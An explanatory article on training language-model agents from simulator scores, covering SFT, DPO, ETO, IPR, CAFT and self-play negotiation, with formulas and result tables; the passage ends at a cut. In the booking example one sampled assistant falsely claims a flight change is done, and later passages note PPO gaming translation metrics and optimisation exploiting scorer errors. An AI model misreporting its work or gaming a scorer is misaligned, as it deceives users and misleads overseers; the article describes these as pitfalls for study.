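# Fine-tuning language models on simulation feedback with supervised learning or direct preference optimisation, and where the gains level off

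## How a simulation's score becomes a training signal

Fine-tuning on simulation feedback trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. A simulator takes the model's output and produces what happens next. It can be any program or model that does this, such as a game engine, a physics model or a second language model acting as a customer. Each attempt gets a score based on what happens in the simulation, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main attraction is that people don't have to write out the right answers or compare pairs of answers by hand, which is slow and expensive.

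Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) suit this kind of feedback because both can train on a stored batch of scored attempts. SFT raises the probability of example outputs, in this case the model's own best attempts. DPO takes pairs of attempts and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The improved model can then produce a new batch of attempts, and the cycle can repeat.

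### One pass of the loop

In an invented example, a customer with a seat on a Thursday flight asks a booking assistant to move them to a Friday flight for no more than $200. The prompt contains the request, the airline's rules and a list of tools, such as a flight search. The simulator consists of a mock reservations database and a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and answers the assistant's questions.

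The developers sample four attempts at this one prompt. Sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ:

- The assistant finds a $180 seat, asks the customer to confirm, and changes the booking.
- It moves the customer to a $240 seat.
- It cancels the Thursday flight and never books another.
- It tells the customer that the change is done, without having touched the database.

The full record of a run, including every message and tool call, is called a trajectory. When the conversation ends, a short program checks the database and scores the run 1 if it finds exactly one Friday seat at $200 or less, and 0 otherwise. The four runs therefore score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The developers select trajectories by score, train the model on them, and have the updated model try this prompt and thousands of others again. One pass of generating, simulating, scoring, selecting and training is called a round.

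In *APIGen-MT* (2025), a simulated customer reveals the details of a request turn by turn to an agent working in τ-bench, a test environment with executable tools and company policies. The training data includes only trajectories that pass checks on the final state and the agent's output.

### Keeping the success

The simplest use of the four scores is to keep the successful trajectory, drop the other three and run SFT on what is left. This is filtered fine-tuning; papers also call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning, filtered behaviour cloning or expert iteration. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the kept trajectory:

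$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token, given everything before it. In a conversation, the sum should cover only the assistant's tokens. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) mask out the task description and the environment's replies for their simulated agents, so the model is not trained to predict the simulator.

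If the successful booking has 200 assistant tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 44.6. Training that raises every probability to 0.85 lowers the loss to 32.5 and makes the whole trajectory more than 180,000 times as likely. Small changes per token add up quickly over a long trajectory, which helps explain the large DPO numbers below.

Failures don't contribute to the training, because the objective is the score multiplied by the log-probability of the output (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Human Data*), and a score of 0 removes the term. The method also raises the probability of every token in a kept trajectory, including tokens from unhelpful steps, such as a pointless second flight search before the right seat is booked.

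### Pairing the success with a failure

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO for human judgements, where a person reads two answers and marks the better one. A simulator's scores can supply the mark instead. The successful booking becomes the better output and one of the failures, say the $240 seat, becomes the worse. Together they form a preference pair. DPO first measures how far training has moved the model on a single output $y$, as a log-ratio:

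$$\Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The loss then compares the log-ratios of the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better output (the "winner") and $y_l$ the worse one (the "loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
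- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a fixed copy that usually preserves the model as it stood before DPO began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

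The difference between the two log-ratios, $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

The formula comes from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximise the expected score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's. The penalty guards against mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few repeated kinds. The exact solution reweights the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the score. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the chance that one output beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores. The prompt term is the same for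 both outputs, so it cancels, leaving a classification loss on pairs that doesn't require training a separate reward model.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, for every pair. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the $180 booking by 8 and lowers that of the $240 booking by 12, giving a margin of 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the argument of $\sigma$ is 2, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.881, and the loss falls to about 0.127. The pair's weight in the update also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.12, which is one reason why later steps on old pairs have less effect.

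A margin of 20 means that the odds of the success over the failure have grown by a factor of about 485 million. If each trajectory has 200 tokens, raising the probability of each token in the success by about 4 per cent and lowering that of each token in the failure by about 6 per cent would be enough to produce this margin. A larger $\beta$ reaches the same loss with a smaller margin, which is only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Song and colleagues used 0.1 in two of their environments and 0.5 in the third.

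The loss has two limitations that matter for simulation feedback. It depends only on the margin, so it is the same 0.127 if the success's log-probability falls by 5 while the failure's falls by 25, even though the model has become less likely to produce the good booking. It also uses only the order of the two scores, so when a simulator grades on a scale, a pair scoring 1.0 and 0.0 counts no more than a pair scoring 0.6 and 0.5, unless the developers select or weight the pairs themselves.

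### Four attempts, four methods

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs labelled good or bad instead of pairs. It matched or exceeded DPO's performance on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

Online reinforcement learning generates and scores new outputs continually during optimisation, whereas SFT and DPO usually work through a few large batches. Its best-known algorithms for language models are PPO and GRPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe GRPO as weighting each output by its score minus the average score of its group.

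The methods differ most in what they can do with an uninformative group of attempts:

| Method | Scores 1, 0, 0, 0 | All four fail | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | imitates the success | nothing to learn from | imitates all four |
| DPO | up to three pairs | no pair | no pair |
| KTO | one good example, three bad | four bad examples | four good examples |
| GRPO | one weight of +0.75, three of −0.25 | all weights zero | all weights zero |

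SFT ignores failures, while DPO needs two outputs with different scores for the same prompt. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths problems, they skipped roughly half the prompts in each batch because the answers were either all right or all wrong.

### Where the loop came from

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used this loop before chat models existed, to train a neural network for the board game Hex, and named it expert iteration. A tree search runs thousands of simulated games from a position and finds a better move than the network would propose alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the next search. The final program, which started with no knowledge of good play, beat MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program. Most language-model versions replace the tree search with drawing several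 samples and keeping the good ones.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the idea to written reasoning. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned on it, and repeated the process until further rounds added little or nothing. Because this method discards failures, the model has nothing new to learn from once it stops solving new problems. To get around this, they revealed the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. When Singh and colleagues later tried this, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

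In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (August 2023), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues adapted the loop to graded scores and tested it on machine translation. They sampled a large batch of translations, fine-tuned on those that scored above a threshold, then raised the threshold and fine-tuned again on the same batch. This let them reuse one compute-intensive round of sampling for several rounds of training. The DPO paper, published the same year, relied on human judges. By October, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues had replaced those judges with automatic rule checks, which they could run on the output of a driving simulator.

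### Choices that define a round

Two projects can both report "three rounds of DPO" and have done rather different things.

Methods differ in which model each round of training starts from. Zelikman and colleagues go back to the original model every time, so only the data carry over, while Gulcehre and colleagues continue from the latest model. Singh and colleagues compared the two and found similar results on the trained task, but restarting from the original model led to much better transfer to other tasks.

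The choice also affects traits that nobody set out to train. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs without filtering them by score. Under SFT with restarts, the trait mostly faded or held steady. Under DPO, it grew reliably when each cycle continued from the last model, but mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted. Their preference pairs favoured the trait by construction, because they always labelled the newer model's outputs as preferred over the original model's. In a simulation loop, the trait would grow this way only if it were more common in winning outputs than in losing ones. That can happen by accident, for instance if the model is chattier in conversations that end in a completed booking.

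With DPO, developers must also choose whether to keep the reference model fixed or update it. If they replace it with the latest model after each round, as Song and colleagues do, the margin on every pair returns to zero and the loss to 0.693. The model can then move further, and $\beta$ no longer keeps it close to the original model. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), which describes a model that captions video with sound, gives a practical reason to update the reference model. A single round of DPO stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, by which time the model had moved too far from the reference model for the old samples to guide it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) gives a reason not to update. If a model has learned from mislabelled pairs, using it as the reference for the next round carries its errors forward.

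A team can reuse the same prompts in each round or use new ones, which is easy if the simulator can generate new situations. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, used the same 8,000 maths questions for six rounds but raised the sampling temperature (which controls randomness) after the third, when progress had nearly stopped. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 per cent on five benchmarks. Two models trained by online reinforcement learning from the same starting point and with the same amount of data averaged 48.8 and 47.7 per cent. The DPO run took about three days on a single GPU.

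The clearest evidence on how long a round should last comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths and varied how often the copy generating answers was updated to match the copy in training. DPO raised the model's score on the Math500 benchmark from 47.4 per cent to 53.7 when all the answers came from the original model, to 58.9 when the generator was refreshed every 100 updates, and to 58.7 when it was refreshed at every update. GRPO reached 58.1. The last three scores are too close to rank. Refreshing the generator clearly helped, but doing so at every update brought no measurable further gain, at least for a model of that size in 2025.

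### What produces the score

Scores come from three kinds of source, and each kind goes wrong in its own way.

Fixed rules are the most transparent kind of scorer. Yang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the steps of driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. Software converted the steps into a small controller, and a model checker, which works through every possible sequence of events, tested it against 15 traffic rules. Of two answers, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred answer in a DPO pair. One early answer had the car look at the light, check for traffic and pedestrians, and then turn. The checker found that the light could turn red and a car could arrive from the left while the vehicle was still waiting for pedestrians. Training on about 3,000 pairs raised the share of rules satisfied from 60 per cent to above 90. Such a scorer ignores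 any requirement that nobody wrote down as a rule.

A learned physical model is a neural network trained on the results of physics calculations. It can estimate the energy of a proposed crystal, for example, in a fraction of the time a calculation takes. Its estimates contain errors, and a loop that selects the highest-scoring outputs will tend to select those whose errors raise their scores.

In the third kind, a language model plays a person, and the score is the simulated person's rating, reply or decision. A simulated user can also take part without scoring, as in the booking example, where the simulated customer only talks and the points come from a rule applied to the database. If the score had been the customer's satisfaction instead, the assistant that falsely announced a completed change could have scored as well as the one that made it, because the customer never sees the database.

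### Three measures of success

The score in the training simulation is the easiest result to report, but it shows little more than that the optimisation worked. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that PPO could quickly exploit weaknesses in two automatic measures of translation quality, so that the scores rose while the translations got worse.

A score on held-out tasks is more informative. Yang and colleagues tested their driving model on tasks absent from the training data, and the number of satisfied rules rose there too. Song and colleagues further divide held-out tasks into new tasks of a familiar type and variations the agent has never seen. But held-out tasks normally share the simulator and the scorer with the training tasks, so the test won't reveal a flaw in either.

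Only a result with real people or real physics avoids that problem, and it is the rarest of the three because it costs the most. Human raters judged Gulcehre and colleagues' translations better than those of an ordinary supervised model. Yang and colleagues argued for real-world use indirectly. An object detector performed about equally well on simulated and real street images, so they reasoned that a controller using those detections should behave the same way on a real road. That is a reasonable argument about what the car detects, but the comparison does not test whether the simulator's pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones.

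## Agents trained on their failures in simulated shops, laboratories and homes

Filtered fine-tuning discards failed runs. In *Trial and Error*, Song and colleagues introduced Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which instead uses them as the worse run in each DPO pair. They tested ETO in three text-based simulators that score runs by fixed rules, and kept repeating the training loop after it had stopped helping.

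### Three simulators and their scores

WebShop is an imitation online store that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built from about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. The agent reads a request, searches, clicks on products and options, and buys something. The purchase ends the run and determines the score:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

The request lists $A$ attributes and $O$ options, and the purchase matches $a$ of the attributes and $o$ of the options. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for the wrong kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under $90. It has two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the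 denominator is 4. An agent that buys the right shoe for $80 without selecting the colour scores 0.75. Human experts averaged 82.1 out of 100 and met every requirement 59.6 per cent of the time.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates primary-school experiments, with simple models of heat, electricity, chemistry and living things. In one of its 30 tasks, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It fetches the fork from the kitchen, wires it into a circuit with a light bulb, and puts it in a blue box if the bulb lights up or a green one if it doesn't. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the agent meets subgoals, so an unfinished experiment can still earn partial credit.

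Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) created ALFWorld, a simulated home with six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it in a particular place. Song and colleagues score each run there as either 1 or 0, so an agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop when the task calls for a hot one gets the same 0 as an agent that never finds a potato.

ScienceWorld and ALFWorld each have two test sets. The "seen" set resembles the training tasks. Tasks in the "unseen" set differ more from them, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water, or working in rooms absent from the training data.

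### Pairing expert runs with failed ones

ETO begins with supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. Song and colleagues had 1,938 for WebShop, 1,483 for ScienceWorld and 3,321 for ALFWorld. People produced some of them, search algorithms produced the ScienceWorld runs, and GPT-4 produced others for WebShop, of which the researchers kept those scoring above 0.7. Each action comes with a short written rationale.

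The resulting agent tries every training task once. If its score differs from the expert's, the two runs form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring run as the better output. After DPO on these pairs, the updated agent tries the same tasks again.

One WebShop example shows the kind of mistake such pairs can correct. The task was to buy a hair growth treatment in the "3pc" colour for less than $40. The SFT agent found a suitable product, reasoned that it was already a three-piece set, and bought it without selecting the option, scoring 0.5. The ETO agent clicked "3pcs" before buying and scored 1.0. When two runs in a pair share their opening steps, the shared tokens cancel out of the DPO margin, so the training signal comes from the point where the runs diverge.

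The agent generates new failures each round, but the better output in each pair is usually the same expert run as before. On ALFWorld, no run can score higher than a successful expert run. The number of pairs also shrinks as the agent improves. If the SFT agent succeeded on its training tasks 60 per cent of the time, as it did on the seen ALFWorld test, 3,321 attempts would give about 1,300 pairs. The real number was probably lower, because the agent had already trained on expert solutions to those tasks.

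### Gains over imitation

Song and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model even in 2024. Its average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT on expert runs | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
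| Filtered fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Most of the improvement over the untuned model came from imitating experts. Filtered fine-tuning, which added the agent's own successes to the expert data, gained only another half a point on WebShop. The agent's attempts probably included little better behaviour to select, since even picking the best of ten by actual score barely beat a single attempt (the best-of-10 row).

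ETO added 4.3 points to the SFT score on WebShop and 12 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The share of those ScienceWorld tasks completed rose less, from 73.5 to 78.2 per cent, so much of the 12-point gain came from meeting more subgoals rather than finishing more experiments. On WebShop, the agent fully satisfied 75 of the 200 test requests, compared with 66 after SFT. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, but ETO beat SFT on all five test sets. It also raised WebShop scores by 4.4 points for Llama-2-13B and 6.1 for Mistral-7B.

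In *RRO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later found a similar gain with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which scored 48.9 on WebShop after SFT and 52.3 after ETO. Three methods that rate individual steps reached between 61 and 63.

The PPO results are weak evidence about online reinforcement learning today. Song and colleagues blamed PPO's poor ALFWorld score on unstable training, made worse by the binary reward. By April 2026, *DPEPO* (2026) reported 98.2 per cent success on ALFWorld and 61.4 per cent on ScienceWorld with a newer online method. In November, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) also described agents nearing the maximum score on ALFWorld. Training can still be unstable, though. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) lists 16 online training runs that ended with validation scores below 5, including nine on ScienceWorld, five on WebShop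 and one on ALFWorld. Scores in most of the ScienceWorld runs never rose much, while the WebShop and ALFWorld runs ended with lower scores than they started with.

### More rounds, lower scores

Two rounds of ETO improved the agent on WebShop and ScienceWorld. Further rounds brought no sustained improvement, and scores began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than SFT alone. The table above reports ETO's best results, using two rounds for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld.

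Song and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of new data. The expert set is fixed and the agent keeps exploring the same training tasks, so the pairs become repetitive and the model overfits to them. They think ALFWorld's binary reward worsens the problem because it doesn't measure partial progress.

This is plausible, but their experiment changed only the number of rounds, so it shows when performance fell but not why. They could have tested the explanation directly by adding new tasks or new expert runs in the third round and checking whether scores kept rising. To test the role of binary rewards, they could have converted WebShop's scores to pass or fail. Comparing WebShop with ALFWorld doesn't isolate the effect of binary rewards, because the two also differ in their tasks, the amount of training data and the value of β. Song and colleagues also don't report whether scores on the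 training tasks kept rising while test scores fell, as would be expected with overfitting.

In a follow-up from an overlapping team, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) kept the expert set and training tasks fixed but compared individual steps as well as whole runs. Their agent follows an expert run up to a certain step and then chooses its own action. To estimate the value of that action, a frozen copy of the SFT agent tries five times to finish the task from there, and the final scores are averaged. On ALFWorld, where a run either succeeds or fails, three successes out of five give the action a score of 0.6. If the agent's action scores sufficiently below the expert's and its run also ends with a lower score, the two continuations form a DPO pair.

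They ran this method, called IPR, for five rounds with Llama-2-7B. The ALFWorld column below covers unseen tasks, and InterCodeSQL is a simulated database that the agent queries:

| Round | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

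On ALFWorld, performance still declined eventually, but it peaked in the third round instead of the first and never fell below SFT. The loop can therefore keep helping beyond the second round even with a fixed set of experts and tasks. The eventual decline is still consistent with overfitting, which is how Xiong and colleagues explain it.

Their method also differs from ETO in that its loss includes an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the better run. DPO alone can lower that probability. Removing the SFT term lowered scores more than removing either kind of DPO comparison. The WebShop score fell from 71.3 to 61.8 and the InterCodeSQL score from 61.3 to 31.7. Part of ETO's decline may therefore come from repeating the DPO loss over several rounds, and not only from stale data. Xiong and colleagues didn't run the full five rounds without the SFT term, so this remains a hypothesis.

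Step-level comparisons alone are not enough to improve on SFT. When Song and colleagues tried a simpler version that judged each action by the final score of a single continuation, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β brought it back to 62.8, still slightly below SFT.

Some developers now refresh the training data between rounds. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, adds new demonstrations of tasks the model still fails and removes reinforcement learning tasks that the model currently cannot solve or already solves reliably. This approach fits Song and colleagues' diagnosis, but the project changed too many things between rounds to be a controlled test of it.

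### Why SFT comes before DPO

Song and colleagues also tried WebShop without any expert trajectories. They sampled several runs per request from the untuned Llama model at a temperature of 1.0 and trained only on those:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| DPO alone | 12.5 |
| Filtered fine-tuning alone | 48.4 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then DPO | 51.2 |

DPO made the untuned model worse, but improved the same model after filtered fine-tuning. The poor quality of the untuned model's runs probably explains the difference. It fully satisfied only 7.5 per cent of requests, so many pairs would have contained a poor purchase and a worse one. DPO can reduce its loss on such a pair by making the worse purchase less likely, without making a good purchase any more likely. Filtered fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the model's few good runs. Once good runs are common,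 the pairs provide more useful contrasts for DPO.

The two-stage sequence closed about three-quarters of the gap between the untuned model and SFT on expert data, which scored 63.1. This is a substantial improvement without demonstrations, but it comes from one model in one environment where the model could already earn some reward. If an untuned model scored zero on every ALFWorld task, filtered fine-tuning would have no successes to train on.

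Later work also supports using SFT before DPO. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trained models to use tools in Korean conversations, DPO without prior SFT performed poorly at both 3.1 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse on every measure except collecting missing details from the user. *LiteSearch-VL* (2026) began with a 2-billion-parameter search agent that gave a final answer to only 3 of 1,240 questions. SFT on a stronger model's runs raised its average accuracy to 28.4 per cent. DPO then added a smaller refinement, which the paper describes as no substitute for SFT.

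### Adding an explanation of the mistake

An ETO pair marks one whole run as worse than another but does not identify the faulty action. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which makes failures usable in SFT by explaining what went wrong.

The model being trained, the student, first attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every turn using information hidden from the student, such as the correct actions and the scoring criteria. When it finds a mistake, it writes a short critique and the action the student should have taken. The training example keeps the mistake in the conversation, adds a message flagging it, and uses the critique and corrected action as the target. For instance, the target might explain that the student clicked "Buy Now" before choosing a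 colour, and then give the correct click. Correct turns remain in the data at a tenth of the weight. At test time, the student works without the expert or any flags.

Zeng and colleagues trained four student models on WebShop and on the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, a customer service simulation with tools and a simulated user. CAFT beat training on the corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Training on critiques without the corrected actions also worked better than training on the corrected actions alone.

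In a second round, the updated students made new attempts and the expert reviewed them again. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. On WebShop, a success means satisfying every requirement, so these figures aren't comparable with ETO's average scores.

| Student | WebShop: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | τ²: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 72.1 | 24.5 | 46.6 | 48.2 |
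| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 42.4 | 52.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 65.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 60.3 | 58.8 |

The second round improved every student on WebShop, by 5.3 percentage points on average. Each gain was less than a third of the first-round gain, and this flattening recurs in later cases. On τ², the two smaller Gemma models improved slightly, Nemotron didn't improve further, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma lost almost all of its first-round gain. New critiques of new mistakes therefore don't guarantee further progress. With only two rounds, the experiment can't show whether WebShop scores would later fall as they did under ETO.

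CAFT also depends heavily on the expert's hidden information. Without it, success on τ² fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller students. The method is therefore easiest to apply where developers already have a correct solution for every task. The expert doesn't have to be a stronger model, though. Gemma 4 31B improved in the first round by learning from critiques that another copy of itself wrote with access to the answers.

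In a further test of the remaining mistakes, the expert corrected Nemotron's actions during WebShop runs. It intervened 5.99 times per run before CAFT and 2.66 times afterwards, yet success with this help fell from 81 to 75 per cent. The trained agent made fewer mistakes that the expert could spot, but the ones it missed did more damage.

Zeng and colleagues also used CAFT to prepare Nemotron for online reinforcement learning on τ². They ran 300 steps of GRPO from three starting points: the original model, a model trained to imitate the expert's runs, and the CAFT model. The CAFT version finished about 5 points above the other two on held-out tasks and took about 60 steps to match the original model's best result. Imitating the expert raised the reward on training tasks, but held-out results were no better than when GRPO started from the original model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that imitation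 had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then reinforced. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark.

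## Ten rounds of supervised fine-tuning on simulated negotiations

In most of ETO's training pairs, the better run came from experts. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) started without expert runs. They had GPT-3.5 negotiate with a copy of itself, kept the dialogues that scored well, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds.

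Researchers call this kind of training self-play. It helped AlphaGo reach superhuman strength at Go, where one player's win is the other's loss. The theoretical guarantees for self-play cover only certain games of that kind. In a negotiation, both sides lose if they can't agree, and habits that work with a copy of the model may not work with a person. Liao and colleagues therefore also paid people to play with the trained models.

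### Dividing books, hats and balls

The game is Deal or No Deal, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* along with 5,808 dialogues between human players. Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the objects. Each can score at most 10 points, and they can't both score 10 in the same game.

The players exchange messages until one of them submits a private list of the objects they are claiming. The other must then submit a list without further discussion. If the two lists add up exactly to the pool, the players receive points for their objects. Otherwise, both get 0.

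In an invented game, Ana and Ben have one book, two hats and three balls to divide. For Ana, a book is worth 1 point, a hat 3 and a ball 1. For Ben, a book is worth 4 points, a hat 0 and a ball 2. If Ana takes both hats and one ball, she gets 7 points, and Ben gets 8 for the book and the other two balls. But if Ana mistakenly lists two balls for herself, the players have claimed four balls in total, and both get 0.

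Liao and colleagues added a parameter, λ, that controls how much a player cares about the other's points. A player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$, where $X$ is their own points and $Y$ is their partner's. The original game has λ = 0 and is semi-competitive, because the players want different things but both need a deal. With λ = 1 the game is cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive. Ana's and Ben's rewards for three possible deals would be:

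| Ana takes | Ben takes | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats, 1 ball | 1 book, 2 balls | 7 and 8 | 15 each | −1 and +1 |
| 2 hats | 1 book, 3 balls | 6 and 10 | 16 each | −4 and +4 |
| 2 hats, 3 balls | 1 book | 9 and 4 | 13 each | +5 and −5 |

Ana has no reason to give up her single ball in the semi-competitive game, but in the cooperative game she should give it to Ben, because it is worth twice as much to him.

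### What the filter keeps

In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 records, one from each player's side of each game. Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the records with above-average rewards.

The threshold moves with the average score, so what passes the filter changes over the rounds. The untrained model reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 per cent of games, or about 34 out of 500. Its average semi-competitive score was 0.4, so any record with at least one point passed. Once the average approached 6, a player needed a decent deal to pass, and a 9–4 split would contribute only the record of the player who scored 9.

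The low starting score was not due to one bad prompt, since ten alternative prompts gave semi-competitive averages between 0.18 and 0.52. With the default learning rate multiplier, early models got worse, so Liao and colleagues used one four times as large.

### Scores with a copy and with people

| Game | Self-play: before | After | Highest possible average | With people: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
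| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 15 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

GPT-4 without training on the game averaged 4.3 and 8.8 in self-play. The trained GPT-3.5 did better, although both models are now far behind the best current models.

The scores with people come from 1,175 games in which crowdworkers played with the model from every second round. Their pay depended mostly on the points they earned. In the cooperative game, the untrained model did much better with people than with a copy of itself, because people steered it away from mistakes, for instance by suggesting which objects to propose. People had less reason to help in the semi-competitive game.

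Cooperative scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. At round ten, only 64.0 per cent of these games ended in agreement, although the model still reached agreement in 91.0 per cent of games with a copy of itself. Even if every deal with people had been worth the highest possible average of 15, the overall score would have been about 9.6, so it had probably fallen by at least two points. Liao and colleagues reported no scores beyond round ten because scores tended to level off or decline.

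### Learning to finish the game

The model mainly learned to complete a valid game. Before training, it broke a rule at least once, for example by submitting an invalid proposal, in 56 per cent of cooperative games and 14 per cent of semi-competitive ones. Five errors in a row ended the game, which happened in 22 per cent of cooperative games. After training, errors occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of games. The model also became less likely to invent objects, misstate its own values or contradict what the players had agreed.

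In the semi-competitive game, agreement rose from 6.8 to 96.4 per cent in self-play and from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent with people. Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement in scores to the model completing more games, and found no sign that it had learned better negotiating tactics.

In the semi-competitive game, the self-play score and the agreement rate both rose about 14-fold. An agreed deal was worth about 6 points per player both before and after training, so the score rose because the model reached agreement more often. In the cooperative game, the score rose about 17-fold and the agreement rate about 13-fold, so the average deal also improved, from roughly 10 points to 13. The early figures come from only a few dozen agreements, but the improvement suggests that cooperative training taught the model something about choosing a good division as well as reaching agreement.

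Even so, many semi-competitive deals wasted points. Only 46.0 per cent of games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, one in which neither player could gain without the other losing, compared with 89.6 per cent in cooperative self-play.

Cooperative dialogues grew much longer, and their vocabulary held steady or expanded. The players often told each other their exact values, which makes it easier to find the best division. Semi-competitive dialogues, by contrast, became shorter and used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suspect that long arguments tended to go off track and end without a deal, so the filter removed them. The smaller vocabulary is an early sign of the loss of variety that often accompanies repeated training on a model's own outputs, although scores still rose here.

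### Starting from a trained model

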